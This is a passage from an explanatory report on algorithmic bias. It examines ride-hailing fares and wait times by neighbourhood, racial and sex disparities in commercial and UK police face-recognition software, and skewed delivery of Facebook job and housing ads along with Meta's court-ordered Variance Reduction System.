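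Brown's Los Angeles research included records of 6.3 million Lyft trips from 2016. Lyft reached areas housing 99.8% of the county's population, and people in low-income and majority-Black neighbourhoods took more trips per person than those elsewhere. People in majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods took fewer than those in majority-white or majority-Black ones. The number of households without a car was the strongest predictor of use, so heavy use may reflect need more than good service. Records of completed trips also leave out people who gave up waiting.

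Results from other cities were less favourable. Borowski and colleagues cite research that found longer waits in Chicago's communities of colour, fewer pickups in New York's lower-income areas, and longer waits at night in Seattle areas with more racial-minority residents. Cities differ in layout, car ownership and segregation, so Atlanta's result can't be assumed to hold in Chicago. The Seattle findings suggest that results can also vary within a city, depending on the time of day and whether researchers compare areas by income or by race.

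### Fares in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to give it anonymised records of their trips, which the city publishes. Pandey and Caliskan started with 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and kept about 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records. They calculated the average fare per mile in each of 1,159 census tracts, areas with roughly 1,200 to 8,000 residents. Then they picked a threshold t, such as 50% non-white residents, and compared the tracts on either side of it:

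d(t) = (average fare per mile below t − average fare per mile above t) / standard deviation of fares per mile.

They repeated this for many thresholds and took a weighted average of the results. For trips ending in a tract, the average effect size was −0.32 for the share of non-white residents and −0.28 for the share below the poverty line. The minus sign means fares were lower in tracts with smaller shares of non-white or poor residents. For trips starting in a tract, the figures were −0.22 and −0.19. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The largest demographic difference was by age, with higher fares in neighbourhoods where more residents were under 40.

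High demand may explain the higher fares in young neighbourhoods, where people take many trips, but it cannot explain those in non-white neighbourhoods, which had fewer trips relative to their area. Trips to non-white neighbourhoods took longer per mile, which could account for some of the gap because fares depend partly on time. Pandey and Caliskan also suspect a shortage of drivers, either because drivers avoid these areas or because the companies' bonuses draw them elsewhere. They could not check this because the companies do not publish where drivers are or which requests go unfilled.

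The statistical test was probably too lenient. It compared the observed difference with differences between randomly chosen groups of tracts, but neighbouring tracts tend to have similar fares and similar residents, so large differences arise by chance more often than random shuffling implies. Wang and Mu's method allowed for this similarity. Some of the Chicago results also changed between versions. Lu (2020), in *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas*, reported that an early version had found higher fares where house prices and education levels were lower, but the final version found the opposite. The result for non-white neighbourhoods did not change direction.

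Both companies replied to the early version. Lyft told Lu that the study did not appear to account for many factors that affect prices, including the time of day and the purpose of the trip. Uber said it does not condone discrimination "whether through algorithms or decisions made by our users", and warned against treating a correlation as a cause. These objections are reasonable, but the companies hold the driver and request records that could resolve them.

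### How trip length can create or hide a gap

Trip length can distort a comparison of fares per mile, but neither company mentioned it in its reply. Suppose a fare is $4 plus $1.50 a mile. A 2-mile trip then costs $7, or $3.50 a mile, while an 8-mile trip costs $16, or $2 a mile. The table uses invented data in which every trip is one of these two lengths and passengers in West pay a 10% surcharge.

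| Neighbourhood | Share of trips that are short | Short trip, per mile | Long trip, per mile | Average fare per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | $3.50 | $2.00 | $2.60 |
| South | 80% | $3.50 | $2.00 | $3.20 |
| West | 20% | $3.85 | $2.20 | $2.53 |

South looks 23% more expensive than North, but the gap disappears when you compare trips of the same length. West looks slightly cheaper than North, although its passengers pay 10% more for a trip of the same length. Differences in trip length could therefore have produced the gap that Pandey and Caliskan found, or hidden part of it.

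Pandey and Caliskan's taxi data provide a partial check on whether shorter trips explain the higher ride-hailing fares per mile in non-white neighbourhoods. Chicago's Yellow Cab charged $3.25 plus $2.25 a mile, so short taxi rides also cost more per mile. If people in these neighbourhoods took shorter trips, their taxi fares per mile should have been higher too, but Pandey and Caliskan found no significant link. This suggests that trip length isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because taxi passengers may travel different distances and the taxi records were so unreliable that the researchers discarded more than two million rides with implausible fares.

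### Why a neighbourhood's race is not a passenger's race

The Chicago records do not include passengers' race, and Pandey and Caliskan warn that nobody can infer it from where a trip begins or ends. Brown makes the same point with the example of a low-income neighbourhood whose bars attract visitors from elsewhere. If 80% of a neighbourhood's residents are Black but white visitors take most of the trips, a surcharge there falls mainly on white passengers, even though the records would show higher fares in a Black neighbourhood.

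Neighbourhood averages can also hide discrimination against individuals. If drivers often refuse a Black passenger who lives in a mostly white district, those refusals count towards the average for a white area. Comparing neighbourhood averages can neither prove such discrimination nor rule it out. Experiments like those in Boston and Los Angeles can detect it, but only on the routes and at the times the researchers choose.

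Area data are still the right evidence for some complaints, such as that residents of a mostly non-white neighbourhood pay more for a trip home than residents of a white one pay for a similar trip.

### What trips are worth to drivers

A driver's choice of where to work depends partly on what passengers pay there. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses Chicago's records from 2018 to 2023 to calculate what passengers paid per hour of driving. In 2019, trips in the central region brought in 7% to 13% more per hour than trips in the lowest-paying region. By 2023, they brought in 30% to 40% more per hour than trips on the Far Southwest Side, where payments had also risen, but much more slowly.

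This is compatible with the finding that fares were higher in non-white neighbourhoods, because one study divided fares by miles and the other by hours. Suppose a 4-mile trip has a base fare of $4, plus $1 a mile and 30 cents a minute. If it takes 12 minutes, the passenger pays $2.90 a mile, which is $58 per hour of driving. If traffic stretches it to 20 minutes, the passenger pays $3.50 a mile, but the trip brings in $42 per hour. A slow trip can therefore be worse for both passenger and driver. The studies also cover different years, and prices changed a great deal in between.

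The public records do not identify drivers, so Dang and colleagues simulated their working days by linking trips where the next pickup was within a mile of the previous drop-off and no more than 15 minutes later. They did this for one week in August 2019 and one in August 2023, then sorted the simulated drivers into groups. In 2023 a new group appeared, with about half its trips in the Far Southeast Side and South Side. Its passengers paid $12.74 per trip (the paper's text mislabels this as an hourly figure). With an assumed 15-minute wait for each trip, that came to about $27 an hour, compared with $46 for a group that worked more at the airports.

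Drivers take home less than this, because the figures include the company's share and leave out costs such as fuel. The simulated days may not match real ones, and using the same 15-minute wait everywhere hides any difference in waiting between districts. However, the regional gap in what passengers paid does not depend on the simulation, and it gives drivers a reason to stay near the centre even if they are not prejudiced. That leaves fewer cars for the South Side, so waits there may lengthen and surge pricing may begin at lower demand. If people then request fewer rides, Uber's forecasts could reinforce the shortage, much as low Prime membership seemed to justify Amazon's gaps.

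Driverless taxis would remove the driver's refusal, but a company would still choose where they run and what they charge.

Companies may also set prices for individuals. The law professor Veena Dubal argued that companies use data to work out how little each gig worker will accept. An Uber spokesperson replied, "We do not tailor individual fares for individual drivers", according to HRM Asia. Chicago's records can't be used to test that denial, or to find out whether passengers get personalised fares, because they identify neither drivers nor passengers. An auditor could test passengers' fares by having two account holders stand together and request the same trip at the same moment, and repeating this with many pairs.

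## Face analysis and face matching sold to companies and police

Face software works from a photograph, so it can treat people differently by skin colour or sex even if nobody gives it that information. Companies sell it for three tasks. Classification puts a face into a category, such as male or female. Verification checks a face against one photograph, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification compares a face with every photograph in a database, and police use it when they have a picture of a suspect but no name.

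Verification and identification both depend on a similarity score. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how close the lists are. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. If the score is above the decision threshold, the software reports a match. A false match can let a stranger unlock someone's phone or, in a police search, make a suspect of someone who looks like the person in the picture.

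Large databases make false matches more likely. If f is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and the database holds N photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

provided that the comparisons are independent. Suppose f is one in 10 million. A search of 180,000 photographs then has a 1.8% chance of a false match, but a search of 19 million has an 85% chance. A threshold that suits a small database can be much too low for a national one.

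### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++, classified faces by sex. Existing test sets contained too few dark-skinned women (the 4.4% and 7.4% mentioned earlier) to give a reliable error rate for them, so the researchers built a new set. It contained portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the top three grades darker and the bottom three lighter. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set.

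The table gives the share of faces that each service assigned to the wrong sex. It includes a second round of tests from 2018, which added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

| Service and year of test | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
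| Microsoft, 2018 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Face++, 2018 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| IBM, 2018 | 17.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Kairos, 2018 | 22.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

Results for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate in 2017 was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

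An unbalanced test set would have hidden even more. One of the older collections consisted of 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. If Microsoft's service had made errors at the same rates on those pictures, its overall error rate would have been

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%,

compared with 6.3% on the new set. A company that tested only on the older collection could have honestly advertised 98% accuracy.

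The darker-skinned politicians came mostly from African parliaments and the lighter-skinned ones mostly from Nordic parliaments, so differences in portrait quality might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa's parliament, whose members have a wide range of skin tones, and found a similar pattern.

### Did publicity lead the companies to improve?

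Raji and Buolamwini ran the second round in August 2018 to find out whether publicly naming companies had made them fix their products, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had higher error rates for that group than any of the three.

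This suggests that publicity worked but does not prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which kind of test they would face. A developer could raise its score on formal portraits of politicians without doing as well on ordinary snapshots.

Amazon disputed the results for its service, Rekognition. Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud business, argued that errors in classifying faces by sex are not evidence of errors in matching them, the task police used Rekognition for. He also said that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that Amazon had run the current one on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference between ethnic groups. The company recommended that police accept only matches with 99% confidence.

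Buolamwini replied that Amazon was selling the function she had tested, whatever else Rekognition did, and that outsiders could not check a test the company ran on its own images. In April 2019 a group of AI researchers that included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio defended the study in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Amazon also did not require customers to follow its advice about thresholds. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it used no confidence threshold.

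Wood was right that a test of classification cannot measure how often a service matches the wrong people. But it was still unclear whether Rekognition's matching was fair, and Amazon had not submitted it to the US government's public tests. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching. Amazon later extended the suspension indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its function that classified faces by sex.

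### NIST's tests of false matches

For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. In verification, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for people from Eastern Europe, and usually higher for women than for men. Missed matches varied much less between groups. A number of algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data causes part of the difference. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no measurable gap in false matches, so a large gap is not inevitable.

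NIST still tests new algorithms, and some of the gaps remain wide. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis. In March 2025, the most accurate system produced false matches 358 times as often among women over 65 from West Africa as among men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. That ratio compares the worst group with the best, so most pairs of groups differ by less. Its importance also depends on the task. If the men's rate were one in 10 million, the women's would be about one in 28,000. That is low enough for unlocking a phone, but a search of 180,000 photographs of similar women would produce about six false matches.

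### The test of the British police system

British police use software from the company Cognitec to search the custody images in the Police National Database, which are photographs that officers take of people they detain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database has about 19 million such images and police run about 25,000 face searches a month, using stills from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software and published the results in December 2025.

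The test reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in a further 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

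With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a system without a threshold always returns somebody, and the threshold is meant to prevent this when the person in the picture is not in the database.

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned at least one false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). People in their twenties had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

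Dividing 5.5 by 0.04 suggests that false matches were about 140 times as common for Black people as for white people. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is very imprecise. The margin of error for white people is as large as the rate itself, as you would expect if all their false matches came from one volunteer. A second such volunteer could have halved the ratio.

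### What happens when police move the threshold

The table shows the results that the laboratory's rates would give if police ran 1,000 searches for Black people who are in the database and 1,000 for Black people who are not, and did the same for white people. A missed match means the software failed to return the right person, and a false match means it returned at least one wrong person.

| Threshold | Missed matches, Black | Missed matches, white | False matches, Black | False matches, white |
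|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 131 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 32 | 31 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 13 | 55 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 | 237 | 24 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 510 | 116 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 24 more Black people and 18 more white people who are in the database. It also adds 49 false matches in searches for Black people and fewer than one in searches for white people. Lowering it further to 0.75 finds only three or four more people in each group and adds 182 false matches for Black people.

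The software is the same at every threshold, so whoever chooses the threshold decides how much of its bias affects the public. If pairs of Black women who are strangers tend to get higher similarity scores than pairs of white men who are strangers, using one threshold for everyone will produce more false matches among the women. NIST did not investigate why the scores differ, but its results for Chinese algorithms make unbalanced training data a plausible cause.

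A change of threshold can also look better or worse depending on the measure. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the ratio of Black to white false match rates from about 140 to 4.4, but it increases the number of false matches in searches for Black people from 55 to 510.

A very high threshold leads to differences between groups in missed matches instead of false ones. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of the Black volunteers, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A missed match may benefit a suspect but not the victims of the crime, and police also use the system to identify missing and dead people. In the laboratory's test, 0.85 was a reasonable compromise. At that threshold, the differences in false matches were too small to be statistically significant, and the software still found 97.4% of the people who were in the database.

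### Who the false matches fall on

The National Physical Laboratory points out that the harm from a false match falls on people whose custody images are in the database, since police may investigate them for a crime they had nothing to do with. The person in the CCTV picture suffers no direct harm. Most false matches are with someone of the same sex and ethnicity as that person, so a high false-match rate for Black women mainly puts other Black women at risk.

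The laboratory also estimated how often each group would appear as the top false match if police searched for groups in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. It found that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. Comparing its estimates at a threshold of 0.70 with the arrest figures it used can separate the two effects. Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the top false matches. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the top false matches, and white men made up 69% and 29%.

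These estimates assume a balanced database, and the real one is probably not balanced. If the 19 million custody images have the same mix as the arrests, about 190,000 show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million show white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test. A larger database contains more lookalikes, so at a given threshold false matches would probably be more common than in the test for every group, and the increase could be greatest for white men. The gap between groups might then be narrower than the laboratory measured.

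Image quality can also change the scores for both true and false matches, so the laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, while police often have only a blurred still from a security camera.

### The higher threshold that police reversed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, describes their response using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered an increase in the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

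The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that meant 3,500 with a potential match instead of 14,000. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but recorded complaints that a "once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

The reported figures don't show how many of the missing matches were correct, so they don't show whether forces lost useful leads. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in every 100 correct matches, but the police lost three quarters of their results. Either many of the lost results were false, or police pictures are so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that correct matches often get low scores. Forces could find out by rerunning old searches from cases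 where they later identified the person.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. But the Home Office stated that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the figure was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75. Police were therefore probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap in false matches was clear.

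The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, did not know about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page.

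### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office's main defence was that people, not software, make the decisions. A trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. After the test, police reissued training and guidance to remind users of these checks. Wilding and Boffey noted that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. But the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said the absence of any known harm was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

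Human checks probably catch many false matches, but the laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't measure how many. Checking is hard because an operator has to tell a suspect apart from the most similar faces the software could find among millions, often using a poor picture. Even if operators catch the same share of false matches in every group, more will still get through in groups where the software makes more of them.

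The Home Office also said it had bought a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this algorithm too, which is from the French company Idemia. A Home Office spokesperson told the journalists that it "has no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, the ministry claimed only that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. Cognitec's software also had no significant variation in false matches at 0.85, and forces had objected to a higher threshold because it gave them fewer leads. The new algorithm will therefore help only if its fair settings still produce enough leads for police to accept those settings.

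Cognitec replied that police were using version 5.5 of its software, that the current version was 5.9, and that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Amazon had made a similar objection in 2019. The objection is weaker here because police were using version 5.5 on real people. If Cognitec is right, customers who don't upgrade can be left with bias that the vendor has already reduced.

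### Inspections and tests in 2026

The government asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate had itself urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

Its findings came out in November 2026, and CaraComp summarised them. UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied on a possible match without making enough other checks, which weakens the Home Office's main defence. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and that some forces had not recorded their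 searches properly. Without proper records, a person who became a suspect because of a false match may never learn why, and inspectors cannot count how often this happened.

Tests of other products had better results. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, which the laboratory tested with the same volunteers, showed no variation between groups in searches of stored images. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* covers a 2026 test of software that checks passers-by against a list of wanted people. The laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 on that product's scale, with lists of 1,800 and 18,000 people, and found no statistically significant differences between groups at 55 or 63. A force that buys the product has to use one of those two thresholds for that finding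 to apply.

Live face matching can harm people faster than a database search, because officers may stop someone within moments of an alert. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, said that police in London detained him for 30 minutes after their cameras wrongly identified him, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court.

No British law specifically governs police use of face recognition. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it intended to introduce one. It also plans an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require forces to publish their thresholds and the error rates for each group. Publishing those figures would have exposed the 2024 reversal when it happened.

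## Facebook's delivery of job advertisements

Biased delivery of job advertisements harms the people the software passes over, whereas a false face match harms someone it picks out. The people passed over are unlikely to notice, because Facebook users can't see which ads other people get. A woman who never sees a vacancy won't apply for it, so she won't appear in the records of any software that screens the applicants.

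Early complaints concerned the targeting options that Facebook gave advertisers. In 2016 ProPublica showed that it could place housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". To settle several lawsuits, Facebook (now Meta) later stopped US advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from choosing an audience by age, sex or ZIP code. But Facebook's software still selects which users within an advertiser's chosen audience see the ad.

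### How an advertisement reaches a user

An advertiser supplies text and an image, describes the people who may see the ad, and sets a budget. It also chooses an objective, such as getting as many views or as many clicks as possible. Facebook then usually bids on the advertiser's behalf. Whenever a user opens a page with space for an ad, Facebook runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The winner is the ad with the highest total value, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give as

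total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose a garage offers $1 per click on an ad for a mechanic's job and aims it equally at 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The rival ads are the same for both sexes, and Facebook predicts that 3% of the men and 2% of the women would click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 3 cents in an auction to reach a man and 2 cents in an auction to reach a woman.

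| Value of the best rival ad | Auctions for men | Won by the garage | Auctions for women | Won by the garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 cents | 800 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 3.5 cents | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |

The audience is 90% male, although men's predicted click rate is only one and a half times women's. This happens because most rival ads are worth slightly more than the garage's ad when the user is a woman and slightly less when the user is a man. An auction can therefore turn a moderate difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the ad, much as a membership threshold can for deliveries.

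Competition between advertisers can skew an ad's audience even if the predictions are equal. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions to reach them.

### The same audience, different pictures and jobs

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested both effects in *Discrimination through optimization* by buying hundreds of ads as ordinary customers, for a little over $8,500. In each experiment, they aimed the ads at the same kind of audience and ran them at the same time, so that the time of day and competition from other advertisers would affect all the ads equally.

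To test the effect of competition, the researchers changed only the ad's budget. When the budget was very low, more than 55% of the people who saw the ad were men. When it was high, fewer than 45% were men. This is what you would expect if women cost more to reach.

The researchers then kept the budget constant and compared an ad about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics. When the ads had no text or picture and differed only in the website they linked to, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Adding text and a headline made little difference, but adding the pictures made the bodybuilding audience more than 75% male and the cosmetics audience more than 90% female.

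Facebook could have produced these differences by responding to who clicked on the ads, or by predicting who would click before anyone had seen them. The researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked. In another test they made pictures 98% transparent, so users saw a white square but the file still contained the image. When they aimed these ads at all US adults, the audience was 58% male for stereotypically masculine pictures and 44% male for feminine ones, about the same as with the visible versions. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images automatically.

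Finally, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Ads for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads.

The figures for race are less certain than those for sex. Facebook reported the sex of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, and inferred race from location. For housing ads they repeated the test with the regions reversed, and the audience still ranged from 51% to 72% Black, depending on the property. They did not reverse the regions for the job ads, so regional differences in demand for certain jobs may have affected those results.

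### Jobs that need the same skills

Facebook could have argued that its ad delivery reflected differences in qualifications. US law lets employers prefer applicants with a qualification the job genuinely requires, and more men than women may have experience of lumber work. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested for differences in delivery that qualifications could not explain. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar skills, at employers or in trades with different proportions of women.

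| Work | Vacancy where men are more common | Vacancy where women are more common |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers male) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers female) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff female) | Netflix (35% of technical staff female) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% of sales staff at car dealers female) | Reeds Jewelers (62% of sales staff at jewellers female) |

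The Domino's figure comes from a British report, although the vacancy was in North Carolina. The mismatch matters little, because the method requires only that the two workforces differ.

The researchers ran both ads of a pair at the same time, for the same audience, with neutral wording and pictures. Anyone in the audience who was qualified to deliver pizza was also qualified to deliver groceries, so a system that considered only qualifications should have shown both ads to about the same proportion of women. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they calculated

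Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the proportions of women who saw each ad, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views, and s is the proportion of women for both ads together. If the true proportions are equal, Z is further from zero than 1.96 only about one time in 20.

The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and the audience was always skewed in the same direction as the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and it was barely significant. Even if LinkedIn had no skew, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result in nine tests.

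But the LinkedIn tests could have missed a small skew. In one of them, women accounted for 232 of 426 views of the Instacart ad (54.5%) and 233 of 474 views of the Domino's ad (49.2%). This difference of five percentage points could be real, but it could also easily be due to chance (Z = 1.6). LinkedIn did not report users' sex, so the researchers inferred it from users' counties, but LinkedIn withheld the county for about 31% to 44% of views. The results do show that job advertising does not inevitably produce a skew as large as Facebook's.

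These ads ran with the objective of getting people to act, such as by applying. Facebook could argue that the advertiser had therefore asked it to find likely applicants, so the researchers ran the ads again with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The skew was generally smaller, but it was still significant in at least two of the three runs for each kind of job. An advertiser's choice of objective can make the skew worse, but Facebook's system can produce a skew even when the advertiser asks only to reach as many people as possible.

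### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over its delivery of housing ads and settled the case the same day. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw housing ads. The settlement did not cover job ads, but Meta later voluntarily applied the system to ads for jobs and credit.

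The Variance Reduction System compares two proportions for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed in the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta has shown this particular ad. For sex, the variance is

½ × (|eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for men + |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for women).

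If the eligible ratio for the garage's ad is 50% for each sex and the delivery ratio is 90% for men and 10% for women, the variance is ½ × (40% + 40%) = 40%. So Meta would have to move 40% of the ad's views from men to women to match the eligible ratio. The calculation for race uses four groups, and Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and ZIP codes.

While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and uses a model to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer. If the system multiplied the garage's bid for women by 1.3, the ad would be worth 2.6 cents instead of 2 cents in those auctions and would win 900 of them, the same number as for men.

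The model receives only a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, not the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, it has the same effect as using those traits directly.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the proportion of housing ads that had to stay within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
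|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An ad within the 10% limit may still be noticeably skewed. For example, the garage could meet the limit while showing 60% of its ads to men.

Imana and colleagues identify larger gaps. The targets count views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. They also give every ad equal weight, whatever its audience size. In a sample of US political ads, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could exempt most views from the 10% limit for race and still meet the target, although there is no evidence that it has done so. A company can also reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the better-served group instead of more people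 in the other.

An outside reviewer, paid by Meta, checked compliance by recalculating the results from figures that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by running identical ads in pairs and labelling one of each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Part of this result follows from the method, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them by averaging the delivery of the ads that used the system. This made those ads more likely to look close to the target.

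The system changed the audience much less for ads labelled as job ads than for those labelled as housing ads. The researchers tested an ad for a hair product, which they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women. Without the system, Black users made up 60–65% of the ad's audience. This fell to 43–44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as an employment or credit ad. The test covered only one product, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary commitment on jobs was weaker than its legal obligation on housing. Meta has not published targets for job ads, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system is achieving what Meta intended.

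On average, the system also raised the cost of reaching each person by 12% and reduced the number of people reached by 9.8%. In some cases, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. The researchers also tested dividing an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. There appears to be no public account of whether Meta kept the system running after that date. New federal pressure seems unlikely, because President Trump issued an order in 2025 against enforcing the prohibitions on unequal effect.

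### Tests and rulings in Europe

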